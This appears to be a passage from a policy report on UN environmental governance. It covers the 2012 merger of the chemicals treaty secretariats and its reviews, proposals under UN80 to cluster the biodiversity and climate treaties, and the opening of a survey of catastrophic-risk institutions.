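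Mexico withdrew the draft on 10 December and submitted a new version for the closing plenary. Switzerland, Russia, Saudi Arabia, the United Kingdom, Qatar and the European Union complained, partly because they had too little time to negotiate it. On 12 December Mexico withdrew that version too, while reserving the right to bring it back. IISD's record shows that Mexico did so after failing to win agreement, although Down To Earth wrote that the assembly had dropped the resolution without explanation.

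The critics included both rich and developing countries. Switzerland had a stake because Geneva hosts several treaty secretariats, and at the same session it offered to host the new chemicals panel that Kenya wanted for Nairobi. Russia's complaint fits less well with Brazil's closing statement for BRICS, which called for a greater role for Nairobi, though a government can support that in a general statement and still dislike a particular text.

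The United States was absent from many of the discussions, according to Dialogue Earth, so its opposition alone cannot explain why the draft failed. The US government said it had chosen to step back from negotiations on all the assembly's texts. At the end of the assembly, it dissociated itself from every resolution and decision and from the ministerial declaration. It also criticized "bloated multilateralism" and said it was reviewing its membership and funding of international organizations. On 7 January 2026 it announced its withdrawal from 31 UN bodies but formally remained a member of UNEP.

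Governments also disagreed over UNEP's budget and the accompanying four-year strategy. According to IISD, they argued mostly about what UNEP could do rather than the size of the budget. Delegates disagreed on whether to approve the strategy or only take note of it, and some objected to its language on climate change and plastics. They approved it only after deleting references to UNEP's director working with the UN Security Council and the Human Rights Council. Andrés Del Castillo, a lawyer at the Center for International Environmental Law, told Dialogue Earth that a group of countries dependent on fossil fuels had also made UNEP drop its recognition of links between the environment, gender and human rights.

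The final decision set the Environment Fund at $200 million for two years, which keeps it at the yearly level it has never reached.

### Whether finance could have bought agreement

Offers of money had helped win developing countries over before. Kaniaru's account suggests that promises of funding helped bring them to Stockholm, and the Montreal Protocol's fund made it easier for them to accept limits on the gases they used. But in the ozone talks, negotiators could estimate and cover the cost of converting a factory or replacing a chemical. Nobody could estimate the cost of complying with a WEO's future rules, because those rules were unknown, so governments could not easily say how much money they would need in return for joining.

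UNEP's budget of $1.1 billion for 2026 and 2027 comes to $550 million a year, about 0.01 per cent of the $5 trillion a year at the lower end of the UN climate chief's estimate for carrying out the environmental agreements. If a WEO with the same budget ran on compulsory dues, a country with a hypothetical 20 per cent share would owe $110 million a year, and one with a 0.01 per cent share would owe $55,000. Low dues might reassure a small state about joining, but they would not pay for its waste plants or sea walls.

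A larger offer would have worked only if developing countries believed donors would pay it. If a government expects to lose $50 million a year from new rules and thinks donors will deliver only half of any pledge, it needs a pledge of $100 million a year to break even. The 1972 recommendation and the permanent shortfall in the Environment Fund gave developing countries good reason to discount such pledges. Someone also had to fund the offer. The United States opposed an agency, and France put no money into its own campaign. At UNEA-7, governments were still arguing over whether funds should come only from developed countries or also from others.

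Some objections had little to do with money. Saudi Arabia wants each treaty to remain independent, the United States does not want new mandates for UNEP, and cities that host secretariats want to keep them. A generous and credible offer of funding might have won over many of the poorer members of the Group of 77, perhaps enough for a majority in the General Assembly, but it probably would not have produced the consensus governments wanted.

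Donors would have had to give up some control as well as money. Developing countries wanted a say in how the money was divided, and the Montreal Protocol's fund had given them one by requiring any vote to win majorities among both rich and poor countries. UNEP's donors instead increased their control by earmarking more of their contributions.

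## The joint secretariat of the Basel, Rotterdam and Stockholm conventions

While governments were failing to agree on a WEO, they combined most of the staff of three treaties on chemicals and waste. This is the best available test of what a partial merger achieves. Each treaty kept its own law, members and COP, so no government had to ratify anything. The process still took ten years, from 2002, when UNEP's governing body first encouraged it, to 2012, when the treaties got a single secretariat.

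### One chemical under three treaties

The Basel Convention covers hazardous waste that crosses borders. The Rotterdam Convention covers international trade in hazardous chemicals and pesticides. Once its parties list a chemical, each country states whether it will accept imports, and exporting countries must make their companies comply with that decision. The Stockholm Convention covers persistent organic pollutants, which break down very slowly, travel long distances and build up in animals and people. Its parties must stop or restrict the production and use of listed chemicals.

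Polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), oily liquids once common in electrical transformers, fall under all three conventions. The Stockholm Convention set 2025 as the deadline for taking equipment containing PCBs out of use and 2028 as the target for dealing with the waste. If a company wants to import PCBs, the Rotterdam procedure applies. A country that scraps old transformers but has no plant that can destroy the PCBs may have to ship the waste abroad under the Basel Convention's consent rule.

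Many substances come under only one or two of the treaties. For example, a very toxic pesticide that breaks down quickly can qualify for the Rotterdam list but not the Stockholm one. But the treaties overlap enough that the case for closer cooperation among them can rest on more than lower office costs. *An NGO View on Synergies and the ExCOPs* (Lloyd-Smith 2010), a paper for the campaign network IPEN, presented such cooperation as a possible framework for managing chemicals over their whole life cycle.

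### Ten years of matching decisions

The Cartagena outcome of 2002 singled out the chemicals treaties as a good place to start. The Rotterdam and Stockholm conventions had not yet come into force and had only interim secretariats, so there were fewer existing arrangements to undo than there would have been later.

Each shared service needed matching decisions from all three COPs. The table draws on the chronologies in Boljkovac and colleagues and in the first official evaluation, *Review of the arrangements adopted pursuant to the "Synergies Decisions"* (Risby and Amador, 2013).

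| Step | Basel | Rotterdam | Stockholm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree to study closer cooperation | Mid-2005, through a working group | September 2005 | May 2005 |
| Set up a joint working group | Late 2006 | October 2006 | May 2006 |
| Adopt the group's recommendations | June 2008 | October 2008 | May 2009 |
| Hold simultaneous extraordinary COPs | February 2010 | February 2010 | February 2010 |
| Approve a joint work programme | October 2011 | June 2011 | April 2011 |
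| Hold ordinary COPs back to back | April–May 2013 | April–May 2013 | April–May 2013 |

The joint working group had 45 members, 15 from each treaty, with one chair from the North and one from the South. It met in Helsinki, Vienna and Rome between March 2007 and March 2008. It did most of the detailed bargaining, so the COPs received a finished package. The group recommended shared services and managers, coordinated use of the treaties' regional training centres, and more compatible national reports.

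A few Basel parties feared that their treaty, the oldest of the three, would lose importance beside the other two. Some developing countries thought the reorganization was being run from the top and would take money away from work on the ground. In response, the decisions specified that the treaties would remain legally independent, the reorganization would be cost-neutral, the parties would review it, and any savings would go towards helping countries carry out the conventions.

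In February 2010 the three COPs met together in Bali, Indonesia, alongside a session of UNEP's governing body. They adopted identical "omnibus" decisions that made the joint services permanent, put the three budgets on the same cycle, called for joint audits and created one executive post for a two-year trial. Voluntary contributions initially funded that post. Donors, above all Switzerland, which hosts the Geneva staff, also paid for studies, extraordinary meetings and interim arrangements. With this funding, the reorganization had no net cost to the treaties' budgets.

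Jim Willis, a former head of chemicals control at the US Environmental Protection Agency, became the first joint executive secretary in April 2011. That December he published a plan to replace the three secretariats with one. Only five countries, the European Union and one observer sent comments, and he put the plan into effect in February 2012.

The new secretariat organized people by function into four branches, for administration, running the conventions, technical assistance and science. When the Stockholm Convention's scientific committee met, for example, one branch organized the meeting and another supplied the scientific content. Staff also began writing 77 standard procedures, because each of the old secretariats had done routine tasks in its own way. They had finished three by July 2012.

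The 2013 COPs met back to back in Geneva, along with a second set of extraordinary meetings. They adopted three more identical decisions on cooperation and ordered a further review, according to the Basel, Rotterdam and Stockholm (BRS) Conventions' *2013 Review of arrangements*. The COPs have since kept to a shared two-year schedule.

### What merged and what stayed separate

| Area | Joined | Still separate |
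|---|---|---|
| Staff | UNEP's staff for the three treaties, under one executive secretary | The FAO's Rotterdam staff in Rome |
| Services | Legal advice, computing, finance, public information and fundraising | Specialist knowledge of each treaty |
| Meetings | COPs in the same place and period, with joint sessions on shared business | The decisions of each COP |
| Technical assistance | Planning and some training | Regional centres under two of the treaties |
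| Budgets | Timing, format and the cost of joint activities | Three budgets, each adopted by its own COP |
| Law and membership | Nothing | Three treaties with different parties |
| Listing chemicals | Exchange of information between scientific committees | Each treaty's committee, criteria and vote |
| Compliance | Some legal support | Each treaty's own procedures |

The limits of the merger are clearest in how the conventions list chemicals. The Stockholm COP can add a chemical by a three-quarters vote if it cannot reach consensus, while the Rotterdam COP always needs consensus. A handful of governments have used the consensus requirement for years to keep chrysotile asbestos off the Rotterdam list. The same officials can now prepare papers for both meetings, but this does not change how many governments it takes to block a listing.

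Technical assistance was only partly merged. Fourteen regional centres serve the Basel Convention and 17 serve the Stockholm Convention. Eight of these serve both, so there are 23 in all. The Rotterdam Convention has no centres of its own, but many of the 23 help with its work anyway, according to Boljkovac and colleagues. Funding is also uneven, because the Global Environment Facility is a formal financial mechanism for Stockholm but not for the other two. A donor may be able to pay for only part of a government project that covers a banned pesticide from import control to disposal.

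### The first official review

The evaluation offices of UNEP and the FAO commissioned Risby and Amador to judge whether the changes had strengthened the treaties, made policy more consistent, reduced administrative work and helped protect health and the environment. They read documents, interviewed people, visited Brazil, the Czech Republic and Uruguay, and sent a questionnaire to the parties. Their evidence ends in August 2012, six months after the single secretariat began work.

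They had trouble getting information. Only 17 of 179 parties returned the questionnaire, and 11 of those were developing countries or former communist countries in transition. Half of the 14 countries they chose for interviews did not respond meaningfully. Of the 73 interviewees they counted, 37 worked for the secretariats and seven represented parties. They asked to interview delegates at the mercury treaty negotiations, but UNEP refused because the delegates were busy. When they requested minutes and correspondence, the secretariat told them none existed.

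The survey percentages should therefore be read with caution. Among developing and transition countries, for instance, satisfaction with legal services rose from 40 per cent before 2008 to almost 55 per cent afterwards. Ten countries answered the first question and 11 the second, so the increase is from four countries to six. The reviewers said the survey was not statistically representative and used it only as background.

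They rated each area as strong, moderate or weak:

| Area | Progress by August 2012 |
|---|---|
| Single management structure | Strong since mid-2011 |
| Finance and administration | Moderate |
| Legal services | Moderate |
| Computing | Moderate, after a slow start |
| Fundraising | Weak to moderate |
| Joint audits | Weak |
| Shared information system on chemicals | Weak; not yet working |
| Coordination within countries | Modest |
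| Regional and global cooperation | Weak to modest |

The results were strongest in the Geneva offices and weaker closer to where people use, store and dump chemicals. Several interviewees thought of synergies as something "for Geneva".

The review offers one useful comparison, between joint services under separate heads and the same services under one. From 2008 to 2010 the secretariats argued over whether to run their own computing or buy it from the UN's Geneva office, and they failed to produce a joint fundraising strategy. Computing made strong progress in 2011, after Willis arrived and set up a task force. Cooperation on fundraising also improved, though the strategy was still unfinished. Michael Stanley-Jones, the first person hired to serve the three treaties equally, also writes in a chapter of Dodds and Spence's *UN80* that having several executives held the process back. But a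 lack of money and staff had also slowed the earlier work on computing, so the change of leadership may not explain all of the improvement.

### Savings, posts and meeting time

The secretariat estimated that the reorganization would save between $2,281,532 and $2,552,498 in 2012–13, or about $1.1 million to $1.3 million a year. Risby and Amador could not check this against earlier spending, partly because they did not get all the data they asked for. Governments had decided to put savings into implementation, so they could not expect lower dues even if the estimate was right. Split equally among 179 parties, the savings would have been roughly $7,000 a year each.

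The merger replaced three heads with one, but it changed the number of posts less than that suggests. The joint head has a higher rank than the three predecessors had at the time of the merger, and in 2012 the secretariat planned to recruit a deputy and four branch chiefs. The number of legal officers stayed at three. Finance had little duplication to remove, because Rotterdam and Stockholm already shared a team of three before the process began, and Basel had a team of four.

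Stanley-Jones thinks streamlining staff saved a significant amount but calls the administrative benefits relatively minor compared with those of joint COPs. A delegate attending all three COPs had to travel in April, June and October in 2011, but could make one trip in 2013. Boljkovac and colleagues add that three simultaneous COPs are more likely to attract ministers, and that small delegations no longer have to prepare for several similar meetings.

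These benefits are plausible, but the first review could not measure them because it stopped collecting evidence eight months before the first back-to-back COPs. It gives no figure for meeting days saved, and neither do Stanley-Jones or Boljkovac and colleagues, even though they support further clustering. The shared schedule reduces the number of trips, but its effect on negotiating time is unknown.

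### The second review

The COPs decided in 2015 to have the arrangements assessed again before their 2017 meetings. Moore Stephens, a British consultancy, gathered evidence between February and September 2016. According to the BRS Conventions' *2017 Review of arrangements*, the firm interviewed 100 people, including 80 per cent of the members of the three COPs' steering bureaux, and received about 150 survey responses. These came from staff, regional centres and partner organizations as well as governments, so the total is not directly comparable with the 17 in the first review. The assessors made 40 recommendations.

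This was a better time for an evaluation, because the single secretariat had been running for four years and had served two rounds of back-to-back COPs. According to Boljkovac and colleagues, the evaluation concluded that the arrangements had brought clear organizational and operational benefits, but that the gains were mainly incremental and managerial. They report this fairly modest verdict in a paper that recommends the model for other treaties.

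### The FAO and other complaints

The single secretariat never included everyone who worked on the three treaties. UNEP and the FAO share the Rotterdam secretariat, with UNEP's part in Geneva handling industrial chemicals and the FAO's part in Rome handling pesticides. The parties had asked Willis to reorganize only the staff under UNEP, and he did not substantively consult the Rome office when he first drafted the plan. The FAO objected to its lack of involvement in January 2012, and some parties raised the same concern.

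This split the Rotterdam staff awkwardly. Those in Geneva joined an organization built around functions, while those in Rome stayed in one built around pesticides and answered to a different UN agency. In 2012 nobody had settled whether or how the Rome office would join the new structure, and in 2015 the COPs asked for a separate report on how it could contribute to the joint arrangements. The obstacle came from two UN organizations sharing responsibility for one secretariat, not from the treaties' environmental rules. An executive appointed on UNEP's side could not reorganize the FAO's staff.

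The regional centres complained that the process was too top-down. The decisions called them partners, but several said that nobody had consulted them on the work programme for 2012–13. One told Risby and Amador that "we are in practice seen as executors of a decision". Most staff in the regional offices of UNEP and the FAO did not know about that programme, although it required their help.

Staff in Geneva supported the merger but found it stressful. Management changes took three years, and during that time staff were unsure about their jobs, duties and supervisors. Morale suffered in some cases, and some people left. Many of the 17 joint activities planned for 2012–13 fell behind schedule, although the reorganization was supposed to improve this work. Staff widely blamed the restructuring and the secretariat officially blamed a shortage of funds; both probably contributed.

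The parties had also asked for the three secretariats to be audited together, but the early audits were separate. In 2011 the UN's internal auditors examined the Basel secretariat, and the UN Board of Auditors examined the Stockholm secretariat. The reviewers could not find a coherent reason for the lack of a joint audit.

### Why reporting is still a "minefield"

In their matching decisions of 2008 and 2009, the COPs asked the secretariats to align the Basel and Stockholm reporting dates and simplify the forms. Rolph Payet, the current executive secretary, still called reporting a "minefield" in 2026, though governments might have expected these to be among the easier changes.

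At the Samarkand meeting, Payet complained of changing formats but was cautiously optimistic about current efforts to harmonize the treaties' compliance procedures and speed up data collection, IPS Noticias reported. Those efforts come 14 years after the secretariats merged.

Part of the difficulty is outside the secretariat's control. The secretariat can design a single reporting form, but the form would still need different data, because Basel reports deal with waste shipments and Stockholm reports deal with the production, use and elimination of particular chemicals. Different people often supply the data, too, and the secretariat cannot make a country's ministries share a database. In June 2012, 56 parties to all three treaties had named entirely different national contacts for each, while 72 shared two or three contacts. Uruguay had four authorities for the Rotterdam Convention alone,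 in the ministries of environment, health, agriculture and foreign affairs.

The shared information system faced similar problems. The parties had endorsed a plan costing $360,000 for 2010–11 to give governments one entry point for data on chemicals and waste. Two years later the system was not working, because the secretariats had not agreed on its contents, the software needed more development and there was too little money.

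### Better control of chemicals or cheaper administration

Neither official review provides good evidence that the merger reduced people's exposure to hazardous chemicals. Risby and Amador had to consider this question but said they could not answer it. Most developing countries had no baseline figures for contamination or health, and few could monitor changes. The second review relied on surveys and interviews, which can show whether officials find the secretariat helpful but not whether less PCB oil leaks into rivers.

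Better pollution data alone would not show whether the shared secretariat had reduced pollution. If PCB levels in the air fell by 20 per cent after 2012, the cause might be the Stockholm Convention's ban, national laws that predate it, or old transformers going out of use. To credit the shared secretariat, an evaluator would need to estimate what three separate ones would have achieved. There is no obvious comparison group, because every party got the new secretariat at the same time.

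Evaluators could more easily study the steps in between, such as new laws, illegal shipments stopped or contaminated equipment destroyed. The first review found few of these. Few of the countries it sampled had brought their laws on chemicals and waste into line. Brazil and Uruguay had committees that brought their ministries together, but both had begun this work years before the synergies decisions, and in Uruguay the environment ministry largely controlled the agenda. A customs partnership covering the three treaties and several others trained officers in many countries, but no independent evaluation had documented a fall in illegal trade or a rise in prosecutions.

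Ivory Coast is the most promising exception, because there the treaties' staff combined their knowledge to deal with an actual problem. In 2006 a contractor dumped toxic waste from the ship *Probo Koala* around Abidjan, and more than 30,000 people reportedly suffered injuries. Legal and technical experts from all three secretariats later supported a project, led by a Basel regional centre, that looked for gaps in the country's laws. The government then developed new regulations, and customs, port and environmental officials received joint training. However, the three secretariats did this work before they merged, and the reviewers do not report whether illegal dumping fell.

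The slides for the 2026 UN80 briefing, which Dodds reproduces, conclude more confidently that successful coordination between treaties has shown they can achieve both "administrative & programmatic synergies". The evidence from the chemicals treaties supports the administrative claim much better than the programmatic one. Three offices became one and delegates make fewer trips, but the estimate of money saved has no verified baseline.

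The secretariat also has little control over whether countries get rid of these chemicals. An analysis of national plans for the Stockholm COP, which Boljkovac and colleagues cite, found that the cost of carrying out the treaty far exceeded the money available through its financial mechanism, especially for phasing out PCBs, monitoring pollution and managing waste. Many countries also lacked laboratories and trained staff, and a saving of about $1 million a year in Geneva would pay for very little of what they needed.

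## Whether treaties on biodiversity and climate can be grouped in the same way

In 2001, Konrad von Moltke suggested grouping related treaties into clusters, but advised reformers to find out first why some treaties work. Reformers can now study the chemicals treaties for this purpose, and the history of those treaties suggests four conditions for a successful cluster.

The treaties' subjects have to overlap, as those of the chemicals treaties do on PCBs, or the joint staff will have little shared work. Most countries should belong to all of the treaties, because otherwise some will help pay for staff who also serve a treaty they never joined. One organization should employ all the staff, because UNEP was able to merge only the people who worked for it, and the FAO's Rotterdam office in Rome stayed outside. Each COP also has to support the change enough to pass the same decisions as the others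 several times.

Treaties are worth clustering if they overlap enough, and the other conditions determine whether governments can cluster them. Having different hosts slows the process and may leave some staff out, but a treaty cannot join at all if its COP refuses to take part.

### Mercury

The Minamata Convention on mercury meets most of these conditions. It restricts products such as mercury thermometers, and the Basel Convention controls their export once they become waste. UNEP provides the Minamata secretariat in Geneva, where most of the chemicals staff also work.

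Minamata's parties have nonetheless kept its secretariat separate. Hugo-Maria Schally, who helped write the paper on lessons from the chemicals merger, points out in a chapter of Dodds and Spence's *UN80* that Minamata already shares technical platforms and training networks with the other three treaties. A full merger would therefore add little beyond shared managers and office services, and the convention would lose an executive secretary who works only on mercury. Some Basel parties worried about a similar loss before their own merger.

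UNEP's director, Inger Andersen, told the General Assembly on 29 June 2026 that the Minamata Convention on mercury could potentially join the chemicals group, according to the United Nations transcript. She spoke of "very real cost savings" from consolidating smaller conventions but gave no figure. None of the thirty delegations that spoke after her discussed moving Minamata.

### The biodiversity treaties

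The biodiversity treaties are harder to group, mainly because so many organizations host them. The table follows Schally's chapter.

| Treaty | Main task | Host |
|---|---|---|
| Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD) | National plans for conserving and using nature | UNEP |
| CITES | Permits for trade in endangered species | UNEP |
| Convention on Migratory Species | Cooperation among countries that share migrating animals | UNEP |
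| Ramsar Convention | Listing and careful use of wetlands | International Union for Conservation of Nature |
| World Heritage Convention | Listing and monitoring of natural and cultural sites | UNESCO |
| Treaty on plant genetic resources | Access to crop varieties and a share in the benefits | FAO |
| Convention to Combat Desertification | National programmes against land degradation and drought | The UN, under the General Assembly |
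| Agreement on marine biodiversity beyond national waters | Protected areas, impact assessments and genetic resources | The UN law-of-the-sea system |

The biodiversity treaties overlap in subject. A wetland can be on the Ramsar list, lie inside a World Heritage site and count towards a national plan under the CBD, so a government may have to report on it three times. The CBD, the plant treaty and the marine agreement all have rules on sharing the benefits of genetic resources.

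The biodiversity treaties work very differently. CITES relies on permits that customs and wildlife officers check at the border. Ramsar relies on cooperation, and the World Heritage Convention mostly on reputation, since its main sanction is to put a site on a list of places in danger. A joint staff could combine the treaties' accounting and meeting services more easily than their expertise.

The treaties also have different members. The United States is active in CITES but has not joined the CBD. If the two treaties shared a secretariat, the United States would want proof that its contribution to CITES was not paying for CBD work, and the extra accounting would use up some of the savings.

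The age of the treaties also makes a difference. Ramsar dates from 1971 and CITES from 1973, so their secretariats have had half a century to develop their own routines. The Rotterdam and Stockholm conventions had only interim secretariats when their clustering began.

Schally recommends starting with the secretariats that UNEP hosts and bringing them closer together. Depending on the results, governments could then look at how to include treaties whose secretariats have other hosts. He also wants joint work plans, a common reporting tool and a shared help desk for all of them.

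Schally also suggests that the Global Environment Facility, which has given more than $22 billion in grants, create a special funding window for projects that meet the aims of several treaties at once. The facility often pays through separate channels for each treaty, which complicates such projects, and CITES, Ramsar and the migratory species convention have no dedicated funding mechanism. The new window could do more for cooperation than a shared office because it would give ministries a financial reason to plan together, and it would not require any secretariats to merge.

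Schally and Andersen both see the Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework, a set of targets for 2030 and 2050, as a common plan for these treaties. But the CBD's parties adopted it, and the other treaties' COPs can each decide how far to follow it. The United States had no vote on the framework because it is not a party to the CBD.

Schally expects resistance from secretariats that want to protect their autonomy, and from countries such as India and Brazil, which are wary of new burdens without new support. He thinks governments would be more willing if they could file one report instead of several. Andersen told the General Assembly that national officials have to write 20-odd reports, and that UNEP has been working on harmonized reporting for the biodiversity treaties.

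### Climate and ozone

Stakeholder Forum, the non-profit that published Dodds and Spence's collection, wants to group treaties into pollution, biodiversity and climate clusters. The climate cluster would join the UN climate convention with the Vienna Convention, the framework treaty on the ozone layer.

The best argument for grouping the ozone and climate treaties is that nearly every country belongs to both. They overlap mainly on HFCs, which the ozone treaties now limit. Ozone specialists have little to offer on the rest of the climate agenda, which includes power stations, forests, flood defences and finance. Governments also resolved the conflict over HFCs in Kigali without a joint secretariat.

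UNEP runs the ozone secretariat but not the climate one. Dodds and Spence explain that the 2002 decisions on clustering left out climate because the General Assembly had set up the climate convention and UNEP had no administrative responsibility for it.

Von Moltke's advice to look first at why a treaty works also counts against having the climate and ozone treaties share staff. Sharing staff would not give the climate talks a narrow subject or a fund like those of the ozone treaties, and it might distract people who now work only on ozone.

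The three clusters would also separate some treaties that depend on each other. Dodds and Spence give the climate, biodiversity and desertification conventions as an example of treaties that could achieve more together, yet their plan puts climate and biodiversity in different clusters. At the June briefing, Colombia asked for closer cooperation among the same three conventions. A government that manages a forest for both carbon and wildlife benefits more from consistency between the climate and biodiversity treaties than from a joint office on climate and ozone.

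Dodds and Spence list ten benefits of clustering, and some go well beyond what the chemicals treaties have achieved. One is a unified system for checking compliance, but the chemicals treaties still have separate procedures. Another is that coordinated policies could prevent renewable energy projects from harming important habitats. But national authorities decide where to put a wind farm, and a joint secretariat could at most give them more consistent advice.

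The collection calls the chemicals merger "proof of concept", which is fair for treaties with closely related subjects and one main host. The merger offers some support for grouping the three biodiversity treaties under UNEP, but very little for joining the climate and ozone treaties.

### Work Package 27

The UN has been considering a more cautious plan as part of UN80. IISD's *UN Explores Transformative Change to Tackle Environmental Challenges* quotes the mandate, which was to assess the present arrangements and propose "possible structural changes and programme realignments on environmental issues". Andersen leads this review, Work Package 27, with Simon Stiell, the head of the UN climate secretariat. The review's first finding was fragmentation, according to the UN's *UN80 Initiative Progress and Next Steps* (April 2026).

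More than two dozen UN bodies and treaty secretariats contributed, including those for mercury, ozone and the three biodiversity treaties under UNEP. The list Dodds reproduces does not name the FAO, which hosts the plant treaty and part of the Rotterdam staff. This omission could cause trouble later, since the FAO had already complained that planners left it out of the chemicals merger.

The reviewers found that UN bodies produce environmental science in parallel and don't rely enough on each other's work. They also found that treaties overlap and leave gaps, that the EMG is underused, and that governments struggle to find the right help. Andersen attributed the problem to weak alignment among institutions, not to a shortage of them. For science, the reviewers thought connecting existing work would help more than major structural reform.

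They made ten recommendations, which Andersen and Stiell presented in June 2026:

| Recommendation | Replies from delegations |
|---|---|
| 1. Recognize that a healthy environment supports the UN's work on peace, human rights and development | Croatia agreed; Russia and Argentina thought it exceeded the mandate |
| 2. Make UNEA the platform for environmental action across the UN | South Korea and Mexico were in favour; Saudi Arabia said UNEA already met its potential |
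| 3. Treat environmental science as a shared UN asset | Australia, Canada and New Zealand agreed; Russia called the change unjustified |
| 4. Upgrade the EMG to "EMG 2.0" | The small island states asked how it would differ from the present group |
| 5. "Explore consolidation options where feasible" | Tajikistan wanted gradual change; Saudi Arabia wanted the parties to guide it |
| 6. Strengthen joint programmes among treaties | Japan was in favour; the small island states asked how each treaty would keep its own arrangements |
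| 7. Share administration and harmonize reports | Uruguay welcomed lighter reporting; Argentina favoured administrative savings |
| 8. Set up a structure to coordinate policy across the UN | The United Kingdom doubted that more structures would help |
| 9. Create support centres that use AI, starting with one for climate | South Korea was interested; Saudi Arabia thought it was too early |
| 10. Work directly with businesses and investors | Russia and Saudi Arabia had reservations |

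Only the fifth recommendation concerns merging treaties or their secretariats. Andersen said it did not apply to "the big conventions, climate and so on", which makes Stakeholder Forum's climate cluster very unlikely. She suggested looking at biodiversity and mercury but left governments to say which treaties might combine. Stiell called the autonomy of the treaties' mandates "an absolute red line".

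Most delegations welcomed better coordination in general terms. The Group of 77 asked how the recommendations would raise money for developing countries. The European Union praised the review but did not want new layers of institutions, and Switzerland wanted an independent evaluation before any reform. The small island states insisted that any consolidation respect the decisions of each COP, a condition UNEP had already accepted.

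Tajikistan's delegate warned that countries with few officials fall behind when procedures become faster but more complicated. A merged biodiversity meeting with parallel talks could leave those countries behind.

Saudi Arabia questioned whether there was a problem to solve. Its delegate said diversity among the treaties "does not necessarily indicate fragmentation" and may reflect specialization. *المملكة*, a report in the Saudi newspaper Okaz, adds that the ambassador, Abdulaziz Al-Wasil, had reservations about wider coordinating powers and new institutions. Russia similarly described the present system as a balance of interests that states had negotiated over decades.

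The review's leaders could not fully answer this in June. They had counted the reporting mechanisms but had not estimated how much money or staff time the overlaps used. China asked for more information about the criteria behind the assessment. Without those estimates, a government that likes the present system has little reason to accept that it is wasteful.

### EMG 2.0 and a forum for ministers

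In the EMG's common approach to plastic pollution, UNICEF looks at the effects on children and WHO looks at the effects on health. In September 2025, the EMG's senior officials continued its working groups on biodiversity, pollution and human rights, according to the *31st Senior Officials Meeting of the United Nations Environment Management Group* (2025).

Andersen said these common approaches lacked a link to the UN teams in individual countries. Under EMG 2.0, the group would pass its advice to those teams, report directly to the Secretary-General and have closer ties to UNEA, the General Assembly and the COPs. When the small island states asked what was new, she said EMG 2.0 would enhance the existing group rather than create a new structure.

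A direct line to the Secretary-General could bring a dispute to someone with more influence than UNEP's director, but agencies and COPs could still refuse to change course. Staffing is another obstacle, since UNEP had already put its plan to place people in country teams on hold for lack of money. The EMG's *SWFS Update 2025* (2025) lists sustainable financing for coordination and stronger incentives to work together among the remaining needs.

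Dodds and Spence also want to bring back the Global Ministerial Environment Forum, which governments replaced with a ministerial segment of UNEA. The forum would meet in the years when UNEA does not and discuss the links between pollution, biodiversity and climate. Ministers would then have a yearly chance to notice a conflict like the one over HFCs before companies had invested heavily in the wrong chemical.

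The forum could advise the COPs but not instruct them. It would also add another trip for ministers while Mexico is asking governments to rationalize global environmental meetings. Mexico told the June briefing that the COP27 climate conference alone had a carbon footprint of 62,695 tonnes, with air travel among the main causes. Dodds and Spence also call the old forum a proof of concept, but in 2008, after it had been meeting for years, UN inspectors found that UNEP still lacked the authority to make the treaties work together.

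### What governments have decided

Andersen and Stiell planned to give their report to the Secretary-General within days of the June briefing. He would then publish a short account of his own views, in August according to Andersen or in September according to the April timetable. IISD expected the final report to be ready for the General Assembly in September. The only later step in the April timetable was that proposals "may be submitted" to governments.

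The final report does not appear to have been public by 22 September 2026, and there is no sign that states had agreed to merge any environmental treaties by then. An opinion article published that day, Inter Press Service's *Nature and the Environment* (2026), still argued for treating the environmental crises as "three coherent families". Its example of a merger the General Assembly had agreed to was between two UN training bodies.

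The same article puts the UN's target for spending cuts at roughly 20 per cent and describes staff moves from New York and Geneva to cheaper cities such as Bonn and Nairobi. The pressure to cut spending could make governments more willing to combine secretariats than the old arguments about coherence did. However, the parties to each treaty pay for much of its secretariat's work, so a cut in the UN's budget would not by itself force a COP to merge its staff with another's.

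Even if governments accepted all these proposals, they would still be far from creating a WEO. UNEP would remain a UN programme, which is less than France and the European Union sought with the UNEO. Each COP would keep its own members, budget and votes, and no organization above the clusters could settle a conflict between them. Brazil went further than most at the June briefing by proposing a permanent Climate Council to help carry out decisions by the COPs and other UN bodies. But its delegate said the council would connect existing institutions without replacing them.

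## Proposals for one international body on catastrophic risk

UNEP has a mandate to coordinate environmental work, but Catherine Rhodes and Luke Kemp, of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, found in *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (2024) that no international body has such a mandate for catastrophic risks as a whole. They first published this survey in January 2020, and its facts date from 2019.

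The two researchers mapped eight hazards and two conditions that make disasters worse (inequality and ecological collapse). For each, they listed the main treaties, organizations, expert networks and campaign groups, then judged what these covered and what they missed. The lists are representative rather than complete, and the ratings are the researchers' own.

Rhodes and Kemp call a risk catastrophic if it could plausibly kill at least 10 per cent of the world's population, now more than 800 million people. *A safe governance space for humanity* (Fisher and Sandberg, 2022) sets the threshold much lower, at harm to tens of millions of people or costs in the trillions of dollars. Covid-19 meets only the lower threshold. Governments that wanted an umbrella body would have to choose a definition early, because a low threshold would take the body into WHO's ordinary work.

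### Who handles each risk

The table shows the position in 2019, according to Rhodes and Kemp.

| Hazard | Main institutions | Largest gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | UN Security Council, International Atomic Energy Agency, Non-Proliferation Treaty, test-ban monitoring network | Further disarmament; plans for the aftermath of a war |
| Biological weapons | Biological Weapons Convention | Inspections; scientific review |
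| Natural pandemics | WHO, the FAO and the world animal health organization | Countries' ability to contain outbreaks |
| Asteroid impact | UN space committee, with networks of space agencies and scientists | Preparation for an impact |
| Volcanic winter | Scientific networks and national observatories | No treaty or responsible organization |
| Extreme climate change | UN climate convention and Paris Agreement | Worst-case warming and tipping points |
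| Solar geoengineering | Non-binding decisions under the biodiversity convention; a ban on hostile use | Rules for civilian research and use |
| Very capable AI | Expert groups and company policies | No direct international law |

Only some treaties have an organization to check compliance. The Chemical Weapons Convention has one, with about 500 staff, a yearly budget of around €70 million and a system of inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention has only a support unit of three people, and talks on an inspection system failed in the early 2000s. The UN Secretary-General can investigate an alleged biological attack, but nobody routinely inspects laboratories to prevent one.

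Asteroids have no dedicated treaty either, yet Rhodes and Kemp thought governments and scientists handled them fairly well. Space agencies and observatories search for dangerous objects, share what they find and study ways to deflect them. They report to the UN's committee on outer space, and a small UN office provides continuity as secretariat for the group that plans deflection missions.

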